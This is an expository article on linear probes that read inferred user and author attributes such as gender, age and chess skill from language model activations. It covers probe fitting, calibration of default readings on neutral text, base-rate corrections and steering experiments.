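# Probing language model activations for inferred author and user attributes

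## What these probes measure

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text. As it processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which carry information about the writer, such as their approximate age, gender and level of education. The writer may be the author of an essay or blog post, or a user typing to a chatbot. Researchers recover this information with probes, small classifiers that each estimate one attribute from the activations.

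A probe returns a probability or score for an attribute, called its reading, on any text, even a question about the boiling point of water. When the text contains little or no evidence about the person, this is a default reading. A gender probe's default probability that the person is male might be close to the real share of men among users, close to 50%, or as high as 95%. The default may come from the model, the probe or the texts used to train the probe, and its source matters to anyone who uses the probe's output as evidence of how a chatbot treats people.

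### Why a text predictor estimates its author

During training, a text predictor assigns probabilities to what comes next using only the words so far, with no separate information about who wrote them. Different people continue the same opening differently, so a good guess about the writer improves the prediction.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes a toy encyclopedia written by three kinds of author in equal numbers. A-authors state only propositions from a set A, B-authors state only those from a set B, and mixed authors draw on both. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small network on them without author labels. A linear classifier on the network's internal state at the fifth token then identified the author type of new articles with 98% accuracy.

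That is probably close to the best possible score. If each token is one proposition and the two sets are equally large and do not overlap, a mixed author has a 1 in 16 chance of writing five propositions that all come from the same set. No reader could distinguish that opening from the work of an A- or B-author, so errors on about 2% of articles are unavoidable. After a single proposition from set A, the correct estimate is a 2/3 probability of an A-author and a 1/3 probability of a mixed author. The estimate should therefore be graded and become more certain as evidence accumulates.

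The network's estimate also affected what it wrote. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state of A-articles, it produced A-type text 89% of the time. Andreas also describes a similar result on real text, published by Radford and colleagues in 2017. In a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews, a single unit tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and fixing the unit's value changed the tone of the reviews the network generated. Age or gender should leave traces in a network's activations for the same reason, to the extent that they change how people write.

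A chat model starts as a text predictor, and its developers then train it further to write the assistant's side of a conversation. The author of the next words is now the assistant, so an estimate of the user's attributes matters only where a good reply depends on them. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of how to style one's hair for a formal event, where the usual answer differs for men and women. The answer to a request to sort a list in Python is presumably the same for both.

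A probe of authors is correct when its reading matches a fact about the writer. For probes of users, however, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* that the relevant target is the model's representation of the user, whether or not it is accurate. A probe that reads "male" for a woman could therefore be correct if the model represents her as a man.

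### From text to activations

A model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a starting list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, several dozen in most current models. In each layer an attention step brings in information from other positions in the text, and a small feed-forward network then transforms the list at each position separately. Each step adds its result to the existing list and does not overwrite it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this as a running sum:

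h_ℓ = h_0 + (everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added)

This running sum is called the residual stream. Most user and author probes use activations that are its values at one layer and one token. In LLaMa2Chat-13B, the open chat model that Chen and colleagues studied, there are 5,120 of these values for each layer and token.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) explains that attention lets the state at each position draw on earlier positions but not later ones, and that the model generates its answer from the last position. Only the last token's state can therefore combine information from the entire text, which is where most researchers place their probes.

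### Building a probe

Probes are trained on labelled texts. Chen and colleagues found no suitable set of real conversations with known user attributes, so they had language models play users of a given age, gender, education or class. For *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) wrote 2,500 prompts in which the user states a gender, race and class outright. The choice of texts matters because a probe learns whatever separates the labels in its training texts, and an invented user may reveal far more than a real one.

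Researchers must also choose which token and layer to probe. Chen and colleagues appended the unfinished sentence "I think the [attribute] of this user is" to each conversation and took the activations at its last token, where the model is about to name the attribute. The appended sentence may help bring out an estimate, but the information was there without it, since probes at the end of the user's last message were only slightly less accurate (91% against 94% for gender).

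Researchers usually fit a probe at every layer and keep the best one. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's best layer was 20 of 40 in one model and 33 of 40 in another. But choosing the best of many candidates inflates its score. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) compared 1,024 attention heads (the parallel units inside the attention steps) with survey data and calculated that the best head could reach a correlation of 0.34 to 0.46 by chance.

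The classifier itself is normally logistic regression:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number called the intercept. The product w·h multiplies each number in the activation by its weight and adds the results. Adding b gives the logit, z = w·h + b, which is the logarithm of the odds, and the sigmoid turns it into a probability. The probe is linear because z is a weighted sum of the activation numbers plus a constant.

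A probe for "male" might have weights w = (1.5, 0.5, 1.0) and intercept b = 0.15. For a text with activation h = (0.8, −1.2, 2.0), the weighted sum is 1.2 − 0.6 + 2.0 = 2.6. Adding the intercept gives a logit of 2.75, and the sigmoid of 2.75 is about 0.94, so the probe gives a 94% probability that the author is male. A text with no evidence about its author might have activation (0.2, 0.4, 0.1). Its logit is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.75, which gives a probability of 68%. This second result depends on the intercept and on where texts of that kind lie along the probe's weights, and the formula doesn't pull it towards 50% or towards the share of men in any real population.

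Fitting means choosing w and b so that the probabilities match the labels of the training texts as closely as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. Success on the training texts proves very little when a probe has more weights than examples, because a linear rule can then almost always reproduce any labelling, even a random one. Chen and colleagues, for example, fitted a gender probe with 5,120 weights to 1,920 conversations. Researchers therefore hold some texts back (20% in this case) and score the probe on those. Laubrock held out whole groups of texts that shared a source, which stops a probe from scoring well by recognising a topic. Barez and colleagues also recommend a control task, which means training the same kind of probe on random labels and counting only the margin by which the score with real labels exceeds the score with random ones.

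Three scores recur in this literature. Accuracy is the share of held-out texts that the probe assigns to the right group. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of texts assigned to a group that belong to it, and recall, the share of the group's texts that the probe finds. Macro-F1 averages F1 over the groups. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random text from the group higher than a random text from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

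AUC depends on how a probe ranks people, not on the exact percentages it gives them. A probe that gives every woman a 90% probability of being male and every man 97% has an AUC of 1. At the usual 50% threshold, however, it labels everyone male, so its accuracy is only 50% when there are equal numbers of women and men. A probe with a good AUC can therefore still be badly calibrated, meaning that its percentages do not match real frequencies.

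### Several groups, and a simpler direction

Chen and colleagues used one-versus-rest training for age, which has more than two groups. They trained a separate probe for each group to distinguish it from all the others. A single classifier would divide 100% among the groups, but these probes' readings are calculated separately and need not add up to 100%. A message could get 10% for child, 15% for adolescent, 20% for adult and 5% for older adult, which might suggest that the probes detected little evidence of age.

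Chen and colleagues use the same design for their gender probes, and remark that separate male and female probes can register "neither" or "both". In practice, this possibility is limited if every training text is labelled either male or female. "Male against the rest" and "female against the rest" are then the same task with the signs reversed, and two fully fitted logistic regressions would give readings that add up to 1.

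A simpler method skips the fitting. Average the activations of all texts by men, average those of all texts by women, and subtract:

v = mean(h for men) − mean(h for women)

This vector, v, is the difference-in-means direction. Its dot product with a new text's activation, v·h, gives the text a score, and higher scores indicate the male side. Converting the score to a probability requires choosing a scale and a zero point. Researchers use such directions more often to change a model's activations than to read them.

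### Decodable, represented, used

A good held-out score shows only that the attribute is decodable, meaning that a simple rule can recover it from the activations. The model computes those activations from the text, and Garg (2026) notes in *How High Is 0.6?* that, by a theorem of information theory, no representation can carry more information about a target than its input does. Any information the probe finds about the attribute was therefore already in the text, and a classifier that sees only the wording may find much of it too.

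A stronger claim is that the model represents the attribute as a fact about the person writing. A probe for "rich" might instead respond to any mention of wealth. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti guarded against this by putting other people into their prompts, such as a rich neighbour for a poor user, so that a probe could succeed only by distinguishing the two. They also tested the probes on messages such as one in which a pregnant user describes a poor Black man giving up his seat for her. The probes still did well, which is decent evidence that the activations link attributes to the right person, at least where the message makes the user's own attributes plain.

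Holmov and colleagues give a reason not to extend the result to ordinary chats. They trained probes on tasks that opened with an explicit cue about the user. Macro-F1 was 0.98 or 0.99 on new texts of the same kind but fell to around 0.4 on natural conversations. However, the standard of correctness changed along with the texts. For the natural conversations, it was the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on that test, so the activations contained information that the cue-trained probes missed.

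The claim that the model uses the attribute is a separate one. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that a variable can be decodable without playing any part in producing the behaviour. Laubrock found a clear example in which linear probes on model activations separated human-written German texts from AI-written ones well, but the same models did poorly when asked which was which and often ranked the texts the wrong way round.

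The usual test of use is steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and v can be a difference-in-means direction or a probe's weights. In the three-number example, subtracting w once from the first activation lowers the logit by 1.5² + 0.5² + 1.0² = 3.5, from 2.75 to −0.75, and the reading drops from 94% to 32%. This arithmetic would produce the same drop with any model, so the evidence has to come from the model's output.

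Chen and colleagues steered LLaMa2Chat-13B towards "male" and then towards "female" on 30 questions, and asked GPT-4 to match each pair of replies to the two settings. GPT-4 matched 93% of the pairs correctly, compared with about half expected from guessing. The steering direction came from probes at the end of the user's message. Probes on the appended sentence predicted gender more accurately, but steering with their weights lowered GPT-4's score to 80%, so the direction that best predicts an attribute is not always the most effective for steering.

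Any large enough change to a model's activations disturbs it, so steering experiments need random directions as a comparison. In Llama-3.1-8B, Holmov and colleagues found that steering with a random vector changed 13% of the model's answers about the user, while an ordinary difference-in-means direction of the same length changed only 21%. A direction they trained for the purpose changed 78%, but it also changed 37% of the answers about attributes it was not meant to affect. Barez and colleagues accordingly treat steering as evidence that a direction influences behaviour, but not as an explanation of how the model produces that behaviour. Deleting the direction from the activations is also inconclusive if the output stays the same, because the model may hold the information in a second place.

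Steering can also change a model's activations more than any real message would. Researchers can test ordinary use by changing the evidence in the prompt and comparing the outputs. Robbani did this with Mistral-7B, asking it to predict how demographic groups answer survey questions. At some places inside the model, the distances between groups correlated with the distances between real people's answers, at up to 0.63. Yet replacing the whole identity in the prompt, such as one age group and party with another, changed the predicted answers by less than 2% of their error.

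## What a calibrated default reading would be

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) defines calibration as P(Y = 1 | s) = s, where s is the reading and Y = 1 means the person has the attribute. If a gender probe is calibrated, 70% of the messages it reads as 70% likely to come from a man do come from men.

For a message with no evidence about its sender, Bayes' theorem settles what the reading should be. For gender, its log-odds form is:

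log-odds(male | text) = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the author is a man before anyone looks at the text. In a population with 60 men for every 40 women, they are 1.5. The likelihood ratio is how many times as likely men are as women to write the text. If men are three times as likely, the log-odds are ln 1.5 + ln 3 = 0.41 + 1.10, or about 1.50, which is a probability of 82%. If men and women are equally likely to write it, the likelihood ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the calibrated reading is the population's base rate of 60%. A reading of 50% would be correct only in a population with as many women as men.

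A text is neutral here only if it gives no evidence about the attribute. A question about a Python error can be evidence of the asker's gender without mentioning gender, if men ask it more often.

### Whose base rate

The formula doesn't specify which population supplies the prior. Since the model learned its expectations from its training text, the people who wrote that text are one natural choice. Outsiders can rarely count them, because the exact composition of a model's training data often remains unknown (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025, *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*). People who write web pages and books are also a different population from people who type to a chatbot.

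The users of a product are easier to describe, but they change. OpenAI estimated that as many as 80% of ChatGPT's users were male in the first weeks after its release, according to Axios' *The ChatGPT gender gap is closing* (2025). Among users with typically masculine or feminine names, the feminine share rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Names are only a rough guide to gender, but on these figures the correct default for a neutral message fell from perhaps 80% male to about 48% in under three years. A probe fitted at the start would still give the original reading. The correct default also varies by country. Typically feminine names accounted for most usage worldwide by June 2026, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), but masculine names still predominated in countries such as Pakistan and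 Mali. An open model that thousands of developers build into their own products has no single population of users.

A probe learns the class shares of its training set, not those of either population, and researchers often balance the training set by design. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of a popular balancing method, explains that this makes the classifier's probabilities too high for the group that is rarer in reality. The review cites a 2022 study by van den Goorbergh and colleagues in which balancing the data for logistic regression damaged calibration without improving AUC. The review also found no measure of calibration in any of the 71 empirical studies it examined. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) fitted its probes with rebalanced classes, so it treats their outputs as scores for ranking and reports no calibration figure.

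The relevant population for a claim about how a chatbot treats its users is the people who use it. A 50% default from a probe trained on balanced data is correct only for the population that the researchers constructed.

### Moving a reading to another population

If men and women each write in the same way in two populations, the likelihood ratio is the same in both and only the prior term differs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) derives the resulting correction from Bayes' theorem. For two groups, it amounts to adding a constant to the logit:

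new logit = old logit + ln(π / (1 − π)) − ln(π₀ / (1 − π₀))

Here π₀ is the share of men in the probe's training set and π is their share in the target population. The last term is 0 when the training set is balanced. Moving from a balanced population to one that is 60% men then adds ln 1.5, about 0.41, to every logit, so a reading of 50% becomes 60% and one of 80% becomes 86%. The added constant would be 0.53 for ChatGPT's classifiable users in January 2024 and −0.08 for those in July 2025.

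These amounts are small compared with 2.75, the logit of the 94% male reading that the LessWrong post *What gives you away: how LLMs form opinions of you* reports for a neutral question. The target population would have to be 94% men to raise a 50% default to 94% this way.

The correction requires the sample from each class to be random or complete, which matters a great deal for probes trained on invented users. King and Zeng (2001) state this condition in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, where they studied sampling separately from each class, such as taking all the wars in a period and a small random sample of the peaceful cases. Their example of a mistake is comparing liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of Americans without the disease. The patients also differ in their inclination to seek care, so the classifier partly learns who goes to hospital.

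Artificial training examples can also violate the condition. SMOTE balances a dataset by generating new examples of the rarer class, and *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) tested the prior correction on classifiers trained on data balanced this way. The correction did not reduce their expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between readings and real frequencies, which went from 0.090 to 0.096.

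This could produce a male default. Suppose that a language model role-plays chats as equal numbers of men and women, and that 80% of the men's conversations contain no gendered cue but only 5% of the women's do. The likelihood ratio for a conversation with no cue is then 80/5 = 16, which gives a 94% probability that the speaker is a man. The probe would be perfectly calibrated on new conversations from the same source. But real women often ask about train times without giving a gendered cue, and for them the same reading would be badly wrong. Adding a constant to account for the share of men among real users would not fix this, because the error is in the likelihood ratio.

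### Why accuracy cannot detect collapse

Suppose 1,000 neutral messages arrive, 600 from men and 400 from women. For every message, one probe gives a probability of 0.60 that the sender is male, and another gives 0.94. At the usual threshold of 0.5, both label every sender male, so both are right 60% of the time. Both also have an AUC of 0.5, since neither ranks any message above another.

The Brier score separates them. It is the average squared difference between the reading and the truth, with 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and lower is better:

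- For readings of 0.60: (600 × 0.40² + 400 × 0.60²) / 1,000 = 0.24
- For readings of 0.94: (600 × 0.06² + 400 × 0.94²) / 1,000 ≈ 0.36

When every message gets the same reading p, the score simplifies to π(1 − π) + (p − π)². The first term, 0.24 here, is the uncertainty that no reader of these messages could remove. The second is the penalty for a reading that differs from the base rate π. For the probe that reads 0.94, this penalty is 0.34², or about 0.12.

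A probe can also have the right average and be worse than either. For example, a probe that reacts to irrelevant features of the wording might read 0.94 on 600 of the messages and 0.09 on the other 400, regardless of who sent them.

| Readings on the 1,000 messages | Mean reading | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 on all | 0.50 | 0.25 | 50% (ties broken at random) |
| 0.60 on all | 0.60 | 0.24 | 60% |
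| 0.94 on all | 0.94 | 0.36 | 60% |
| 0.94 on 600 and 0.09 on 400, unrelated to gender | 0.60 | 0.41 | 52% |

The 0.94 probe has collapsed, because it gives nearly all the probability to one group on texts that do not support it. The 0.60 probe has not, even though it labels all 1,000 messages "male". Anyone who had to name one gender for each of these messages would do best to answer "male" every time, so identical labels alone are not a sign of miscalibration. Calibration depends on the probability behind the label, which accuracy does not measure, as Flores and colleagues note.

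Flores and colleagues also explain why calibration can't be the only standard. A weather forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Reporting the base rate in this way is the best a probe can do on neutral messages, but a good probe has to move away from it when a message contains cues.

Collapse can also go unnoticed because most published tests use conversations with plentiful cues. If every test conversation contains strong evidence of gender, a probe can score above 90% no matter what it outputs for a message with no such evidence, such as a question about the boiling point of water.

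### The model's uncertainty and the probe's output

A 94% male reading on neutral text depends on both the model and the probe. An error in the probe can produce that reading even if the model doesn't assume its user is a man.

Fitting sets a probe's intercept, b, to suit the training texts. If the fit doesn't penalize the intercept, the average reading over those texts will equal the share of men among them, but this doesn't determine the reading on a neutral message. With equal numbers of men and women, a probe could read 97% on each man's conversation and 3% on each woman's, which averages to the correct 50%, and still give a neutral message any reading between the two.

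The intercept can hide a default as well as create one. Suppose a model starts with a 94% expectation that its user is male, and its activations hold its log-odds exactly. This default would add 2.75 to the log-odds for every text. In a balanced training set with equally strong cues for both genders, the fit would set the intercept to −2.75 to cancel this, since a constant shared by both labels doesn't help tell them apart. The probe would then read 50% on neutral text, and the model's male default would be invisible. So neither a 50% reading from a balanced probe nor a 94% reading is strong evidence about whether the model has a default.

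A probe with only "male" and "female" classes has no way to indicate that a text contains no information about gender. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad studied the same problem in truth probes, using 16 open models and statements that were true, false, or about things that do not exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified the third kind as true or false, even with an added procedure that let them abstain. Some did so at the words "the", "city" and "of", before the sentence contained a claim. Probes with a third class, "neither", did much better. The equivalent for user attributes is a "no information" class.

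Invented cities are an imperfect stand-in for missing knowledge, because a model might treat a strange name as a sign of falsehood. That problem doesn't affect the probe's verdicts on "the" and "of". No statement is true or false at that point, so the confidence must come from applying the probe where neither of its two answers fits.

A reading in the middle is also ambiguous. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad observe that a score of 0.5 might mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe cannot separate the classes, and that passing a score through a sigmoid does not make it a calibrated probability. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) lists accuracy among its requirements for calling a decoded quantity a belief, but it tests accuracy on data where the model should hold true beliefs, so a probe could pass with any default reading.

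In artificial settings, activations do hold graded estimates. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trained a model on text governed by a hidden variable with eight possible states. An ideal observer of such text can calculate the correct probability of each state at every token. A linear probe fitted to those probabilities, instead of the usual labels, recovered a noisier version of them from the model's activations. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that ordinary language models also hold such probabilities in linearly readable form when they read sequences from simple random processes.

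This is the most direct way to read a model's uncertainty, but it requires the correct probabilities as training targets, and nobody has those for the gender of chatbot users. A good fit also would not show that the model acts on its estimate. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) used probes of this kind to read flight-recommending models' estimates of what a user prefers. The probes' accuracy did not significantly predict how close the models' choices came to the ideal ones.

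### Calibration on unfamiliar texts

Neutral messages are unlike most of the conversations researchers use to train user probes. Recent work on other probes, mainly those that estimate whether an answer is correct, gives some idea of how this difference affects calibration.

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained logistic regression probes to detect wrong medical answers in textbook prose, then tested them on the same material rewritten as patients' questions, clinical notes and casual internet prose. The probes still ranked answers fairly well, losing about 0.10 in AUC on average, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated throughout. The mean ECE across 16 combinations of model and style was 0.34, equal to the gap between a constant reading of 0.94 and a base rate of 0.60.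 For one model, the best cutoff for calling an answer correct ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style.

The ECE was at least 0.19 in all 16 combinations, including those in the training style, so unfamiliar text can't fully explain the miscalibration. Overfitting probably contributed, since the probes had thousands of weights but only 800 training statements, and a close fit to the training labels pushes readings towards 0 and 1. Mishra and colleagues also tried Platt scaling, which rescales the readings using a separate batch of labelled texts. This reduced the mean ECE to 0.135, still well above the 0.05 that researchers usually take as the limit for good calibration.

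In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a much better calibrated probe on 10,000 trivia questions to estimate whether the model Qwen3-14B would answer correctly. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.015 on new questions from the same source, of which the model answered 73% correctly, and 0.014 on a different set, of which it answered 27% correctly. On two further question sets, the ECE was just under 0.08. On mathematics problems, the probe could still rank questions by how likely the model was to answer correctly, but its probabilities were no longer well calibrated.

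The probe tracked a large fall in the base rate without any correction because the activations contained evidence of which questions the model could answer. This result doesn't carry over to default readings of gender, because a neutral message contains no such evidence about the user's gender. If the share of men among users drops from 80% to 48%, a question about train times will still have the same text and get the same reading.

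Other results fall between these two. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) and *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) report that correctness probes transfer reasonably well between similar datasets but unreliably to other domains. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), the ECE of a rescaled probe rose from 0.023 within a domain to 0.156 across domains, while its ranking barely worsened. Probes can also be underconfident, as they were on one unfamiliar benchmark in *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025). A probe's reading of 50% on unfamiliar text may therefore be as accidental as a reading of 94%.

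### Measurements that would separate the explanations

The simplest check is to run the probe on many neutral messages, since a small change of wording can move a single reading, and report the mean and spread of the readings. The default is calibrated if the readings cluster near the base rate of the chosen population, and the probe has collapsed if they cluster near 0.94. The mean alone is not enough, as the last probe in the table shows with its correct mean of 0.60. This check requires a defensible base rate and some assurance that men and women send these messages equally often, but no labels for individual messages.

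With real texts from people of known gender, researchers can draw a reliability curve. They sort the texts into bins by reading, for instance 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.7, and plot the actual share of men in each bin against the mean reading. A calibrated probe gives a diagonal line. Neutral texts need their own curve, because in a pooled sample, messages from men who mention their wives can fall in the same bin and mask the neutral texts' inflated readings. A sample of 1,000 labelled neutral messages is large enough, since the sampling error on the share of men is then about 3 percentage points either way, far less than the gap between 60% and 94%.

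Retraining the probe with a different class balance tests how much of the default reading comes from the balance in the training data. Going from 50% men to 20% should lower every logit by ln 4, about 1.39, so a neutral reading of 50% should fall to 20% and one of 94% to about 80%. If the readings fall by that amount, class balance has the effect the formula predicts, and the rest of the male lean has another source. The readings of a heavily overfitted probe may hardly change, because once a probe separates the two groups perfectly, their relative sizes have little effect on its decision boundary.

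Changing what the training texts contain is a different experiment. Researchers could add neutral messages to the training set, 60% of them labeled "male", and the probe would learn to read about 60% on similar messages. The probe would then be better for estimating who sent a message but worse for discovering the model's default assumption, because the researchers would have chosen the default themselves.

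Researchers could test whether the language model contributes anything to the default by fitting a classifier to the words of the same training texts, without a language model, and applying it to the same neutral messages. If that classifier also returns 94% male for them, the training texts are enough to explain the default.

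## Probes for the writer of a text

Two early studies probed for attributes of a person who was not talking to the model. In the first, the person had written a product review or a social media post. In the second, the person had played a game of chess, and the model was given only the list of moves. Neither study set out to measure default readings, but the first used training sets with very different shares of men and women, which would give its probes very different defaults. The second used a model whose texts all start the same way, so the correct default can be calculated.

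### Age and gender in reviews and posts

In *SocioProbe*, Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested whether RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two families of language models that were standard tools before chatbots, hold information about an author's age or gender. They knew of no earlier work on this question for pre-trained language models. Most of these models learn by filling in hidden words rather than predicting the next one, so the activations at each token can draw on the text on both sides of it. Lauscher and colleagues therefore averaged the activations over the whole text, whereas later studies of chat models usually take those at the last token.

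Their labels came from real people. Reviewers on Trustpilot, a consumer review site, had stated their own age and gender, and the age probe had to separate those under 35 from those over 45. For gender, there were also posts from four other sources, and Lauscher and colleagues drew 20,000 posts from each. The shares of men varied a great deal:

| Source | Share written by men | Macro-F1 from always naming the more common gender |
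|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 79% | 44 |
| Facebook posts by members of Congress | 75% | 43 |
| Posts on Fitocracy, a fitness site | 55% | 35 |
| Trustpilot reviews | 50% | 33 |
| Facebook posts by public figures | 33% | 40 |

If a post contains no evidence about its author, a calibrated probe trained on the Reddit posts should give a 79% probability that a man wrote it, while one trained on the public figures' posts should give 33%, even though both read the same activations. Lauscher and colleagues report scores for whole test sets but not the probes' outputs for uninformative posts, so nobody knows how close their probes came to these values.

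The probe was a small two-layer neural network, which can pick up combinations of activations that a linear probe would miss. With the larger version of RoBERTa, it reached an F1 of 80.68 when predicting the gender of public figures but only 57.32 for members of Congress. Lauscher and colleagues attributed the gap to people's writing reflecting their gender less in formal settings.

The paper doesn't specify which kind of F1 it reports, which makes the first of these numbers hard to judge. If it is macro-F1, the probe scored twice the 40 that a constant answer would get. If it is the F1 for women alone, a probe that always answered "woman" would already score 80. The probe may also have learned to recognise particular people. The paper describes an ordinary split of the posts into training and test sets, without separating authors, so posts by one celebrity could have ended up in both. The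 same risk applied to the politicians, though, and it didn't raise their score much.

A flexible probe can also compute part of the answer itself, so Lauscher and colleagues added a second measure, minimum description length. It counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The first small batch takes one bit per label, as for a coin flip. A probe trained on that batch then predicts the labels in the next, larger batch, and each label takes more bits the less probability the probe gave it. The total is small if the attribute is easy to learn from the activations with few examples.

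Because this measure depends on the probabilities, it can reveal a collapse that accuracy would miss. If 60% of messages come from men, always giving a probability of 0.94 that the writer is a man takes about 1.68 bits per label, while always giving 0.60 takes 0.97. Lauscher and colleagues used the measure only to compare models, where it broadly agreed with F1.

### Layers, models and training data

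Lauscher and colleagues probed every layer and ran each probe five times. Later layers tended to give better scores, but the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. In one version of DeBERTa, early layers were often the best. Scores on a control task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, improved much more clearly from early to late layers. Multilingual models scored slightly lower and showed much the same pattern.

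Higher scores on language tasks did not lead to more accurate probes. DeBERTaV3 scores about 7 points higher than RoBERTa on the grammar task, but its activations were no better for predicting age or gender.

The amount of training text mattered more. Lauscher and colleagues compared small RoBERTa-style models trained on between 1 million and 1 billion words with RoBERTa itself, trained on about 30 billion. The average F1 rose by 2.6 points from 1 million to 10 million words, by 2.0 from 10 million to 100 million, by 0.3 from 100 million to 1 billion, and by 8.6 from 1 billion to RoBERTa's 30 billion. They concluded that models learn about authors late and that the gains had not levelled off. That conclusion rests mostly on the last increase, where the comparison also switches from the small models to RoBERTa, which was trained separately.

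The total gain is about 13 points, so probes on a model trained on very little text already achieved much of the final score. This is consistent with the concern that the probes may be detecting word choice. Garg later fitted a classifier to the words alone as a comparison for probes of chatbot users, but Lauscher and colleagues did not, so it is unclear how much the models contributed beyond the vocabulary already in the text.

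Lauscher and colleagues also probed versions of RoBERTa that other developers had trained further on tasks such as question answering and sentiment analysis. The extra training did not improve the probes' scores for age or gender, and it sometimes lowered them in the last five to ten layers. A chat model may therefore lose some of the information about authors that its base model held, although training for chat differs from training for these narrow tasks.

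### Newer probes of authors

Work from 2026 extends this to current models with clearer results, though its labels are less closely tied to real people. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) studied models that keep a running summary of what they have read, called a recurrent state. Its classifiers estimated the ages of 300 invented authors using only samples of that state. Their average error was 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 years for guessing the median age every time. Their estimate was closer to the correct age than the median was for 216 authors and further from it for the other 84.

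With no evidence of a writer's age, a good age probe should predict something like the median. A large improvement over that baseline suggests that the invented authors' comments contained plenty of evidence about their ages.

*It's How You Ask* (2026) separated two kinds of gender cue in messages to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model. Linear probes distinguished typically feminine from typically masculine wording with 98.8% accuracy, but distinguished messages signed with a woman's name from those signed with a man's with only 71.7%. The paper takes this to mean that the model encodes explicit identity cues more weakly than style. Part of the gap may come from averaging activations over all tokens, as Lauscher and colleagues also did, because an average captures a style that runs through the whole message better than a name that occurs once. The 98.8% also measures how well the probes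 recognise a style, and many people don't write in the style associated with their gender.

Age has the same problem. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) points out that formality often correlates with author age in ordinary text. A probe trained to identify older reviewers could therefore be measuring formality, and would then classify a teenager who writes formally as older.

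### A chess model that estimates skill

Chess is a cleaner case because players have numerical ratings. In the Elo system, a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76%, counting a draw as half a win. The games in this study come from Lichess, a chess site that uses a related system.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two language models, one with 8 layers and one with 16, on 16 million Lichess games. The models were trained only to predict the next character in game transcripts that begin like "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". They were not given the board, the rules or the players' ratings. But strong and weak players choose different moves, so a model that can distinguish them will predict better. Other chess models take the rating as an input. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024),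 for example, represents it as a blend of two learned vectors, one for weak play and one for strong play.

Karvonen first trained a linear probe to predict White's exact rating, which gave an average error of 150 points. A probe on the same model before training, when its weights were random, was off by only 215 points. Most of the players were rated between 1550 and 1900, so a guess near the middle of that range was usually close.

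Karvonen then switched to an easier task, in which the probe classified White as rated either below 1550 or above 2050. By the Elo formula, a player rated 2050 should score about 95% against one rated 1550. The published code, *chess_llm_interpretability*, sorts the games into six equal parts by rating and keeps the lowest and highest, so the two classes are about equal in size and guessing gives 50% accuracy.

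The probe used activations from the full stop after the move number on turns 25 to 35, where the model is about to predict White's next move. Its best accuracy was 90.5% for the 16-layer model and 88.6% for the 8-layer model. With random weights, accuracy was 69.3% and 70.2%, respectively.

About half of the probe's advantage over guessing therefore did not depend on training the chess model. A random network still transforms its input consistently, so a probe can presumably recover crude features, such as how often the capture symbol appears. The other half, around 20 points, better measures what the model learned about skill. Accuracy was highest at the last layer, while a similar probe for piece positions peaked earlier. Karvonen suggests that the model computes the board state and the player's skill in parallel, then uses the skill estimate to choose among plausible moves.

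### Changing the estimate

To test that idea, Karvonen computed a difference-in-means vector from 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones. Adding this vector should make the model predict stronger moves, and subtracting it should lead to weaker ones. Each version of the model played 5,000 games against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a standard chess program, which plays at roughly 1300 Elo. In half of the conditions, the games began with 20 random moves.

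| Model and starting position | Win rate, unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, after random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
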